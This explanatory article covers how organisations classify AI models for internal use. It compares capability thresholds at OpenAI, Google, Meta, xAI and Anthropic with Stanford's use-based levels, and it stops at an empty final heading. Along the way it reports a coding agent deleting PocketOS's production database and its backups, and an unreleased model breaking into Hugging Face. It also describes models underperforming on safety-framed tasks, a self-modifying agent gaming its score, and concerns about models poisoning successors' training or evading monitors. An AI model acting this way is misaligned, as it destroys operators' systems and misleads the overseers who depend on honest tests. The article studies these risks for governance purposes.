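# Safety classification of AI models for internal use, and limits on direct access for self-modifying models

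## What is classified, and what direct access and self-modification mean

Organisations that build or buy AI models sort them into safety levels before staff may use them. A safety level, or tier, determines which safeguards apply to a model and what permissions it has, meaning the data, tools and networks it may access. For example, a software company might let all its staff use a coding model in a chat window to correct faulty functions, but forbid them to call the model from their own scripts with write access to production code, which the company's customers rely on. The model is the same in both cases, but in the chat window a person reads the suggestion before deciding whether to use it, while the script may put a change into service before anyone has reviewed it.

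In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, modeled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels used in United States laboratories, which run from 1 to 4 and each have their own containment rules. A laboratory's level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe, and with AI too it is unclear at first what exactly should be assigned a level.

### Model, scaffold and system

A model, in the narrow sense, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. It takes in text and produces text. To get work done with it, someone has to put software around it, called the scaffold (some writers prefer "harness"). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, meaning a model set up to take a series of actions, as a model coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The whole system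 also includes the credentials the scaffold uses, the databases those credentials open, the logs, and the people who read the logs.

A rating of the model alone can miss unsafe behaviour that appears when the model has tools. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but they mostly test this in conversation. For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came once as plain chat and twice with tools available, such as one that starts a wire transfer or changes a student's grade, and a program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions. With tools and ordinary prompting, models made unsafe calls on between 10 per cent (Command R 7B) and 52 per cent (Qwen3-14B) of the harmful requests they had refused in chat.

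Part of that gap may come from wording, because the tool versions of the prompts name specific tools and the chat versions do not. The five models are also fairly small, with downloadable weights. Still, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, found a change in the same direction in leading open and closed models that handle images as well as text, with a relative rise of up to 68.7 per cent in failures to refuse. The standing instructions in the scaffold matter too. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to them, the rate fell from 25 per cent to 3 for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 for Qwen3-14B.

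Skill seems to depend less on the scaffold, at least for programming and among finished products. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, the same as rerunning an identical set-up. But one scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below both others with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another model. The evidence is less settled outside programming. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models. Agreement ranges from 0.85 on one benchmark to 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where the margin of error is very wide.

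A company that has measured a model's programming skill in one finished scaffold can therefore probably expect a score within a few points of that in another. It cannot assume that a model found to decline harmful requests in one scaffold will also decline them in another. Pass rates also do not measure how much harm a wrong action would do, which depends on what the system can access.

### Developers and buyers

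Internal deployment is the use of an AI model for real work inside an organisation, and two kinds of organisation do it. The first is a developer that uses its own unreleased model. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Such a developer holds the weights, can leave the filters off, and can use the model to work on the next one.

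The other is the organisation that chooses among models it buys. Heaton (2026), in *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?*, relays a Bloomberg News report that Goldman Sachs has limited Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub coding tools to its engineers. Traders and bankers who had used them to monitor client trading flows lost access, while "strats", who work between trading, research and software engineering, kept it. The bank cited productivity and risk management as factors and has not linked the decision to any incident. As reported, the rule depends on the user's role rather than the model's ability. That makes sense for a buyer, which usually cannot inspect or alter a model's weights but can decide which staff use it and which data and tools it can access.

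Papers on developers' internal use of AI disagree about what counts as internal. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reserve the term for systems available only within the organisation that created them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, think this is too narrow, because a developer may sell a model and also use it internally for safety-critical work. They count any model that does privileged work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Delaney and colleagues include released models that run inside the company with wider access or fewer filters. Under the exclusive-use definition, a model would come off a register of internal models on the day of its release, even if its access to the training cluster stayed the same.

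Kwon and Casper describe three ways in which a developer's internal use differs from public use:

- Safeguards are fewer. Public versions come with refusal training, content filters and usage limits. Inside, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.
- Permissions are wider. Staff may rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and the model may read proprietary code, write experimental code, start training runs and call other AI systems.
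- The tasks carry higher stakes. They include analysing detailed data on users' behaviour and, above all, AI research itself. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude".

This account relies on company statements and on reasoning about what such access makes possible, because outsiders can observe very little of it and the law has gaps here. For a buyer, internal and public use differ little in safeguards, since the vendor's filters stay on unless the buyer runs an open-weight model itself. They still differ in permissions and stakes. A purchased agent with access to payroll is in a more sensitive position than any public chatbot.

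### One request by two routes

Suppose an engineer wants a model to find out why the nightly billing job fails, and to repair it.

With direct API access, the engineer writes a short program and holds the key it uses to call the model. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another.) The engineer writes the instructions and lists the tools the model can use, such as reading a file, running a command, or changing the repository. The model can act only by returning text that names a tool and the details of the call. The engineer's program then carries out the action under the engineer's own credentials and sends the output back to the model. This loop runs until the model returns an answer instead of another tool call. The model can therefore do whatever those tools and credentials together allow. The vendor may log the text sent to and from the model, but a record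 of what happened on the company's side exists only if the engineer's program keeps one.

With mediated access, the engineer types the same request into an application. The company's platform team has already written the instructions and set the list of tools. A gateway, a server between staff and the model, runs the tool calls under its own account. That account might be allowed to read the billing code and propose a change, but not to deploy it. The gateway records each call and can block it. A colleague then approves the repair or sends it back.

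Both routes lead to the same model, often through the same API, because the gateway has to call it too. They differ in who holds the key and who sets the terms. Whether API access counts as restrictive depends on the alternative. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* treats it as a restricted form of release, since the more open option is to publish the weights. Inside a company, the usual alternative is a managed application, so API access is the more permissive option.

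An application placed between a model and a system does not mediate access if it does not restrict the credentials the model can use. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a commercial code editor, deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a maker of rental-management software. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had been working on a task in staging, a test environment separate from the live service. According to the founder's account in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it used a token that was intended for a limited function but granted broad permissions at the company's hosting provider. A token with only the intended permissions would have prevented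 the deletion, whatever the model's safety level.

### Three kinds of self-modification

A self-modifying model can change its own weights, its scaffold, or the systems that run, train or supervise it. Ren and colleagues represent an agent as its weights θ and scaffold Σ, and classify self-improvement by which of the two an update changes.

Changing the weights, θ, means training the model. A model may produce the examples or grades used to train it, or it may help to build a successor. Training is slow and needs write access to the weights, so in practice this concerns developers and organisations that run open-weight models. Changes to the weights last, including any damage. Delaney and colleagues worry that a model involved in training could poison its successor's training data or corrupt the AI graders in the pipeline, with effects that might compound over generations and be hard to detect.

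Changing Σ is faster and easier to undo, and it requires no access to weights at all. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that does it. The agent began as a deliberately plain program with two tools, one to run commands and one to edit files, around a model whose weights stayed frozen. The system went through 80 rounds. In each round it:

1. picked an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring;
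2. had that agent study logs of its own test runs, propose one new feature and write it into its own Python code;
3. tested the new version on ten programming tasks, and on more if it did well;
4. added the new version to the archive, provided it ran and could still edit code.

The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The useful edits were mundane, such as viewing a file by line instead of whole, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best. When the researchers had the original agent do all the rewriting, progress tapered off quickly. The improved scaffold also raised the score of a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19 to 59.5 per cent.

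It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to current models. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 per cent of a large sample of SWE-bench tasks that excluded the 45 hardest, using a scaffold with a single command tool. It solved about the same share with two elaborate scaffolds, so rewriting the scaffold could improve results on this benchmark only slightly.

The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and the archive recorded every change. The agents could not edit the frozen model or the procedure that picked parents and maintained the archive. The researchers saw no harmful behaviour, although in one side experiment an agent scored well without solving the problem. The researchers reached the underlying models through the providers' ordinary APIs, so direct access available to any paying customer was enough to build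 a self-modifying agent.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that lets the agent edit more. In the 2025 design, people had written the step that turns test logs into a proposal for the next change. The successor made that step editable too. After runs on paper reviewing and robot training, the rewritten improvement procedure produced agents that scored 0.63 at grading olympiad mathematics within 50 rounds, while the original procedure had a median of zero. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the starting agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format. The researchers also state that they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They kept the evaluator, the task data and the underlying model out of the agent's reach, in part so that it could not game its own evaluation.

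An agent that edited its evaluator would be changing its surroundings, which neither θ nor Σ covers. In a company, these surroundings include code review, access rights, logs and training runs. Changing them can alter what the agent can do, or what people can see of it, without changing the model or the scaffold. Kwon and Casper point to internal systems that call other AI systems, modify the code those systems depend on and launch training runs, and they argue that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk.

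Charnock and colleagues give self-modification of weights and autonomous release of code to production as examples of uses that a developer might prohibit. A ban on self-modification of weights is fairly easy to state. Changes to a model's scaffold and surroundings are harder to prohibit because they can happen during ordinary work. If a team keeps its coding agent's instructions and permission settings in the same repository as its product, an agent with write access to that repository can rewrite its own instructions and permission settings, even though nobody set out to build a self-modifying model.

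## The view that a model should be classified by what it can do

The more capable an agent is, the more harm it could do with write access to its own permission settings. The developers of the most capable models therefore rate the model before they consider who will use it and with which tools. They rate it against capability thresholds, which are specified abilities. If a model has or may have one of these abilities, the developer must strengthen its safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

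### The case for capability thresholds

This view holds that a dangerous ability resides largely in the model itself. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software and write the code to exploit it can do so for a security tester or a thief. Removing its tools or training it to refuse does not reliably remove the ability, and anyone who steals the weights can supply new tools and train the refusals away. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its rules for protecting weights on this point. In Liu and Han's coding tests, changing the scaffold usually moved scores by only a few points, which also suggests that skill belongs largely to the model. Refusals held up much less well when models moved from chat to tools, so ability is a steadier basis for a rating.

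Showing that a model is unable to do something is also strong reassurance. If a developer can show that its model is unable to break into a well-defended network, it does not have to predict what users will ask for, or whether the model might try it unasked. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) accepts a lack of autonomous capability as one reason to conclude that a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) will not cause severe harm. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) notes that many scenarios in which a model escapes human control assume that it is good at hacking. xAI already measures this ability because criminals could use it.

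Developers can measure a model's abilities before anyone relies on it, whereas a record of incidents builds up only after people have started using it. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It starts with automated tests, and for each one it decides beforehand what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. If doubt remains, the company can order a "deep dive", such as red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out the dangerous behaviour, or a study by outside evaluators.

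Thresholds also let a company choose its safeguards before it needs them. When a model is finished and a rival is about to release one, every safeguard looks like a delay. A rule published a year earlier is harder to bend, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Choosing safeguards early also gives engineers time to build them. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a system looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

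These capability thresholds concern catastrophes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The loss of PocketOS's database was far smaller than that, and a model below every threshold could delete another company's database in the same way. A vendor's capability rating can help a buyer assess the worst case, but not decide whether an agent should have access to payroll.

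### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three categories of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, an ability must offer a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must also be one that was not possible with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI studies some other abilities without setting thresholds for them, including long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (performing differently in a safety test than in real use).

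Each tracked category has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. An earlier version of the framework also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because it didn't use them in its decisions.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets,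 given only a general goal.

OpenAI classifies a model as High in self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI's leading indicator of this is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. Its lagging indicator is a full generation of model improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

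OpenAI can test a finished model's hacking ability in a sealed environment. The self-improvement levels are harder to test for in advance, because a model's effect on a company's researchers appears only once they use it. By the time OpenAI saw the lagging indicator, it would already have had months of accelerated research.

Safeguards for High and Critical models apply at different stages because the harm can arise at different stages. A High model is dangerous largely because many people could misuse it, so the main safeguards have to be ready before deployment. During development, OpenAI requires security controls against theft. A Critical model could do damage without being released, so it needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical hacking model, and it worries that self-improvement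 could outpace its staff's ability to oversee the results. Its rule in all three categories is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating specifically requires safeguards on internal use. A model that is skilled at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI depends on to track every other risk. The company must have safeguards against misalignment, such as limited credentials, human approval of actions and a log that nobody can edit, before "large-scale internal deployment", which the framework does not define. For a model that is High in self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls, even though such a model would be helping to build its successor. This gap may matter less than it seems, since a model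 that is good at research engineering will probably be good at hacking too. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new version's attention to misalignment inside the company, which the previous version had barely mentioned. He objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not state how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The wording supports his objection, since safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI describes its lists of safeguards as examples, not a checklist. The framework mainly sets out in advance what triggers a response and leaves much of the response to judgement.

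OpenAI's leadership makes that judgement. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise and stay more protective than the rival.

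OpenAI has since begun to revise the Preparedness Framework, which remains in force. In May 2026 it also published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets Californian and European law. The new document's upper two tiers for cybersecurity largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's wording for High and Critical. It also has tiers for loss of control, and a model reaches the middle tier when it can do an expert's work on long tasks and reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. The document covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

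OpenAI did not finish planning for the Critical level in advance, however. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In August 2026, when it already suspected that its Astra model was Critical for cybersecurity, it was still announcing a revision, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had drawn up stricter security requirements within weeks and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

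### Google's levels for machine-learning research

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, treats misuse of a model separately from the dangers of AI research and misalignment. The misuse thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. They require safeguards on use only before external release because, according to Google, background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model.

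The thresholds for research and misalignment also apply inside the company. There are three:

- **Stealth and situational awareness.** The model knows enough about its situation, and is good enough at getting around basic oversight, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is a "tracked" level, a tier introduced in version 3.1 for harm that would be significant but not severe.
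- **Research acceleration.** The model "has been used to accelerate AI development", and progress has become substantially faster than in the past.
- **Research automation.** The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

Internal requirements depend on whether a deployment is "high-risk", meaning that it could enable a severe threat scenario. Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research. The number of users does not determine the risk level, so a model that five engineers use to rebuild the company's access controls would seem to qualify, while a company-wide assistant for drafting emails would not.

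Before a high-risk internal deployment of a model at any of these levels, Google must:

1. develop safeguards, such as monitoring, auditing or limits on what the model can reach;
2. test how well they would hold up, including against the model itself;
3. assess the risk that remains, adding a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) if the model has reached the acceleration or automation level;
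4. obtain approval from "the appropriate governance function", a body the framework does not name.

None of this is a condition for continuing to develop the model. During development, Google relies on securing the weights, measured on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 3 for models that could accelerate research and level 4 for those that could automate it, but says the whole field must adopt level 4. Under this framework, Google would therefore not have to stop training a model that could replace any of its capability research teams, whereas OpenAI classifies full automation of research as Critical and requires a halt until Critical safeguards exist. Below that point Google is stricter, because it requires safeguards on high-risk internal use once a model can substantially accelerate research, while OpenAI requires only security controls at its High level for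 self-improvement.

The timing of Google's tests weakens this protection. The company commits to a full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, and employees may be using the model well before then. Google also runs lighter checks during development, and it sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to catch a model that might cross one before the next full assessment. But the acceleration level depends on what a model has already done for research, so Google can find that a model has reached it only after the internal use the level is meant to govern.

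Google uses its own progress as evidence because nobody is likely to work much harder than Google at using its models for AI research. Tests for misuse, by contrast, have to be conservative because attackers might work harder than Google's testers to draw out a model's hacking ability. This is a fair argument about measurement, but relying on progress as evidence means losing the advantage of testing a model before using it.

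### Meta and xAI

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, works backward from catastrophic outcomes to abilities. Staff and outside experts describe scenarios that could lead to each outcome, then list what a model would need to be able to do. In one scenario, a model automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find.

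A model is High if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of these scenarios. Meta may then deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. A model is Critical if continued development could itself contribute to a scenario, or if deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta may then continue development only if the catastrophic risks are at acceptable levels. The Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level and decide on deployment.

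Meta counts internal use as a form of deployment, so its High level appears to constrain internal use as well. It considers loss of control about as likely from internal use as from any other kind. For that danger, Meta tracks the loss of its own ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in operation. Because Meta rates models across plausible deployments, its levels combine a model's abilities with the circumstances of its use more than OpenAI's do.

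xAI's framework, in force since June 2026, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company undertakes to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Read literally, that covers more internal use than Google's rules do. But the sections on assessing and accepting risk refer to tiers and thresholds without defining any, so an outsider cannot tell which ability would lead xAI to restrict a model.

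### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, 2023 to early 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for rating models. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed some autonomy. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels as models approached them.

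By version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in May 2025, an AI Safety Level (ASL) had become a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. Each level had a security standard for protecting the weights from theft and a deployment standard for safe use. A model could therefore need ASL-3 security while keeping the ASL-2 deployment standard. The deployment standard covered Anthropic's employees as well as its customers.

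The policy set thresholds in two areas, weapons and AI research. The lower weapons threshold, described at the start of this section, required ASL-3 security and deployment standards. Anthropic expected the higher one, the ability to substantially help a state's weapons programme, to require ASL-4. The lower AI research threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic. It required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk that the model pursued aims of its own. The upper threshold was the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, but it continued to assess models' hacking ability.

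Anthropic fully tested a model if it was notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing. "Notably more capable" meant a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with training efficiency, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. The company then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold even with foreseeable further improvements. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

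Anthropic applied that rule on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had been able to rule out that earlier models had crossed the weapons threshold. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

The research thresholds also became harder to judge. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule them out by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This shortcut stops working once models can do those tasks, and replacing a junior researcher is a much vaguer standard. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests in this area. The company relied heavily on a survey of its own staff, in which no respondent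 thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

When Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3 later that month, it said its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more capable models had appeared before the results came in.

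### Which thresholds constrain internal use

The table sets out what each threshold requires. It leaves out xAI, which has not defined any, and uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

| Threshold | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Security controls only | Safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Safeguards against misuse |
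| OpenAI: High, self-improvement | Security controls only | Security controls only |
| OpenAI: Critical, all categories | Safeguards even during development | Safeguards already in place from development |
| Google: weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation | Protection of the weights only | Safeguards against misuse, and approval |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Risk assessment and approval before high-risk use | Risk assessment and approval |
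| Google: research acceleration and automation | The same, plus a safety case | The same, plus a safety case |
| Meta: High | Safeguards, if internal use counts as deployment | Safeguards |
| Meta: Critical | Safeguards even during development | Safeguards |
| Anthropic: help with weapons (lower threshold) | ASL-3 security and rules for use | ASL-3 security and rules for use |
| Anthropic: automating an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment | ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment |

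OpenAI and Google mostly apply their weapons thresholds at release, because they expect the harm to come from members of the public. An employee of either company could therefore be using a model that had crossed such a threshold with only the company's ordinary safeguards on use. The companies may be right to trust their staff, but that trust doesn't protect against a model that causes harm unprompted, which is why OpenAI makes an exception for hacking.

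### Whether tests understate ability

These ratings all depend on tests, and critics object that tests may understate what a model can do. A model can fail a task it is able to do because it was given a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. OpenAI accepts this and treats any one-off test as a lower bound on ability.

Better scaffolding can reveal a model's hidden abilities. A tester who had used only the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting scaffold would have badly underrated the model inside it. Such underrating is less of a worry in programming, where current models do well even with plain scaffolds, but it remains a worry in fields with less mature scaffolds and when attackers have more time than testers.

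A model might also hold back on tests of its abilities. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16 per cent in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The stated purpose of a task can therefore cut a model's score by more than a third, although these were not threshold tests and the figures do not show whether any rating was too low. A test for dangerous abilities is also safety work, and a model that recognised it as such might do worse on it for similar reasons.

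Misjudgement has already left a model without a safeguard. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Neither account establishes whether a test gave too low a score or staff misjudged what the scores meant, but the model went unmonitored in either case.

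Defenders of thresholds reply that a rating does not have to be exact if the developer leaves a margin for error. Google's alert thresholds provide such a margin, as did Anthropic's allowance for foreseeable improvements. For sandbagging, OpenAI proposes either a testing method that overcomes it or a conservative upper estimate of what the model would score without it.

The other part of the reply is to treat a model as over a threshold when the developer cannot rule this out, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, when it tightened its controls because of preliminary results, some weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

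This handles ordinary measurement error well, but it adds expense and delay. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring, introduced that summer for its most capable models, adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic's experience shows another drawback of caution. Once a company can no longer rule out a threshold for any of its strongest models, they all receive the same rating, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

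Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct for, because the developer has to guess how much the model is holding back. In OpenAI's coding tasks, a tester would have had to raise the lower score by 60 per cent to close the gap. That figure came from comparing the same kind of work under two descriptions, and a developer running a single test for a dangerous ability has no such comparison.

Even a well-chosen margin makes internal use safer only if the threshold applies to internal use. If a Google model came close to the company's cyber threshold, the alert would lead Google to examine the model more closely and perhaps protect its weights more tightly. Google would not have to add safeguards to its employees' use of the model unless the model had also reached one of the levels for stealth or research.

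## The view that the use should be classified, by data, tools and autonomy

An organisation that buys its models can seldom test them for rare dangers. A hospital or university lacks the specialists and unrestricted test versions that OpenAI uses, and a few weeks of trial use would reveal little about what an expert attacker could get out of the model. But the buyer does control which records the model may read, which systems it may change and what it may decide on its own. On this view, the buyer should rate each use by those permissions, so one model can have several ratings.

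### The case for rating the use

Permissions largely determine how much damage an ordinary mistake can do. A model that misreads a spreadsheet in a chat window gives a wrong answer, which somebody may notice. If it can also write to the payroll system, it may change people's pay. Stanford University IT's *Responsible Agentic AI* lists other failures of this kind, such as deleting files, publishing drafts and sending messages to the wrong audience. Agents often inherit the permissions of whoever runs them, so an assistant set up to sort one folder may be able to open every folder that person can.

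An agent's permissions are also easier to determine than its abilities. A company can look up which credentials an agent holds, but it has to infer hacking ability from tests. It can still be wrong about permissions, as PocketOS was about its token, but it can find and correct such mistakes without knowing anything about the model.

Classifying the use also keeps reviews in proportion to the risk. Most of what staff do with a strong model is mundane, and if the model were rated instead, an assistant that tidies emails would need the same review as an agent that screens job applicants. Stanford University IT's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* lets people approve their own lower-risk systems so that reviews do not become a bottleneck.

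### Stanford's three levels

Stanford's framework covers only AI systems that touch administrative data (such as student, staff and financial records), protected health information, or other data in the university's High Risk class. Stanford University IT's *Risk Classifications* puts data in the High Risk class if, for example, the law requires their protection. Social Security numbers and health records are High Risk, while student records are Moderate and published policies are Low.

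Whether the framework applies therefore depends on the data, and an agent's powers matter only once it applies. A research group could give an agent unrestricted control over the group's own unpublished, Moderate Risk results without having to classify the agent.

For systems in scope, Stanford University IT's *Know Your Risks* sets out three levels:

| Level | Criteria | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Serves internal information purposes only; handles only Low Risk data; can only read, search, summarise or cite; does not affect legal or compliance outcomes; has no external exposure; is easily reversible | Complete a self-deployment checklist; make users aware of good practice; keep reassessing the system |
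| Moderate | Reads internal business data for structured analysis; informs internal decisions; uses tools in a limited way within defined workflows | The Low duties, plus regular monitoring, accuracy tests, clear statements of limitations, a feedback mechanism and a person to whom problems can go |
| High | Handles administrative, High Risk or health data, or makes tool calls that affect them; works with some autonomy across systems of record without human oversight; can take actions that are hard or impossible to reverse | The Low and Moderate duties, plus human oversight, a Data Risk Assessment, notice to the data's owner, an annual review and a tested kill switch |

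Stanford's privacy and security offices carry out the Data Risk Assessment. A system from a supplier that the university has not approved needs this assessment at any level.

Stanford's criteria overlap because a system falls under a level if it meets "any of the following" criteria. A tool that only summarises student records meets a Low criterion because it only reads data, and a High one because it handles administrative data. Taken literally, the High criterion would cover almost everything in scope. Stanford's examples suggest a narrower reading, since they place budget forecasting models at Moderate even though these handle financial records. A department that wants less paperwork could use this ambiguity to justify a lower rating, and a cautious one could rate a search tool High.

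### Three categories of agent

Stanford also sorts systems by whose authority they use and who sees the results:

- **Individual agents** work for one person under that person's credentials. Examples are GitHub Copilot and a personal writing aid. The main risk is that sensitive data leave the university in a prompt or attachment. The controls are an acceptable-use policy, training in data classification, a list of approved tools, single sign-on and a search for tools that staff have adopted without approval.
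- **Internal workflow agents** do part of a department's work, such as sorting IT tickets or screening CVs, under a departmental or service account that often has elevated privileges. One error can repeat across thousands of records. These agents need narrowly scoped credentials, a sandbox, human review, full audit logs and a periodic fresh look at the whole arrangement.
- **External-facing agents** deal with applicants, patients, donors or the public, so a false statement can become a legal problem. The department must disclose that people are talking to an AI, filter its output, monitor it continuously and name someone who is on call for incidents.

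When one agent calls another, the controls for the highest category in the chain apply to the whole chain. For example, a personal assistant that sends its work through a public chatbot counts as external-facing.

The category affects which controls apply but not how a system is approved. Low and Moderate systems built on approved tools, including public-facing ones, go live as soon as the person responsible has completed the checklist. Stanford University IT calls this self-certification "a meaningful, auditable act, not a rubber stamp", but a department could release a Moderate chatbot to applicants based on its own assessment.

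Departments must classify a system before they deploy it and update the classification as its capabilities change. New data, new tools, a wider audience or a different underlying model are all reasons to classify it again. Stanford describes the framework as "not a policy or a mandate", which leaves some doubt about how binding these rules are, but staff who certify inaccurately may face discipline.

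### Approved-model lists

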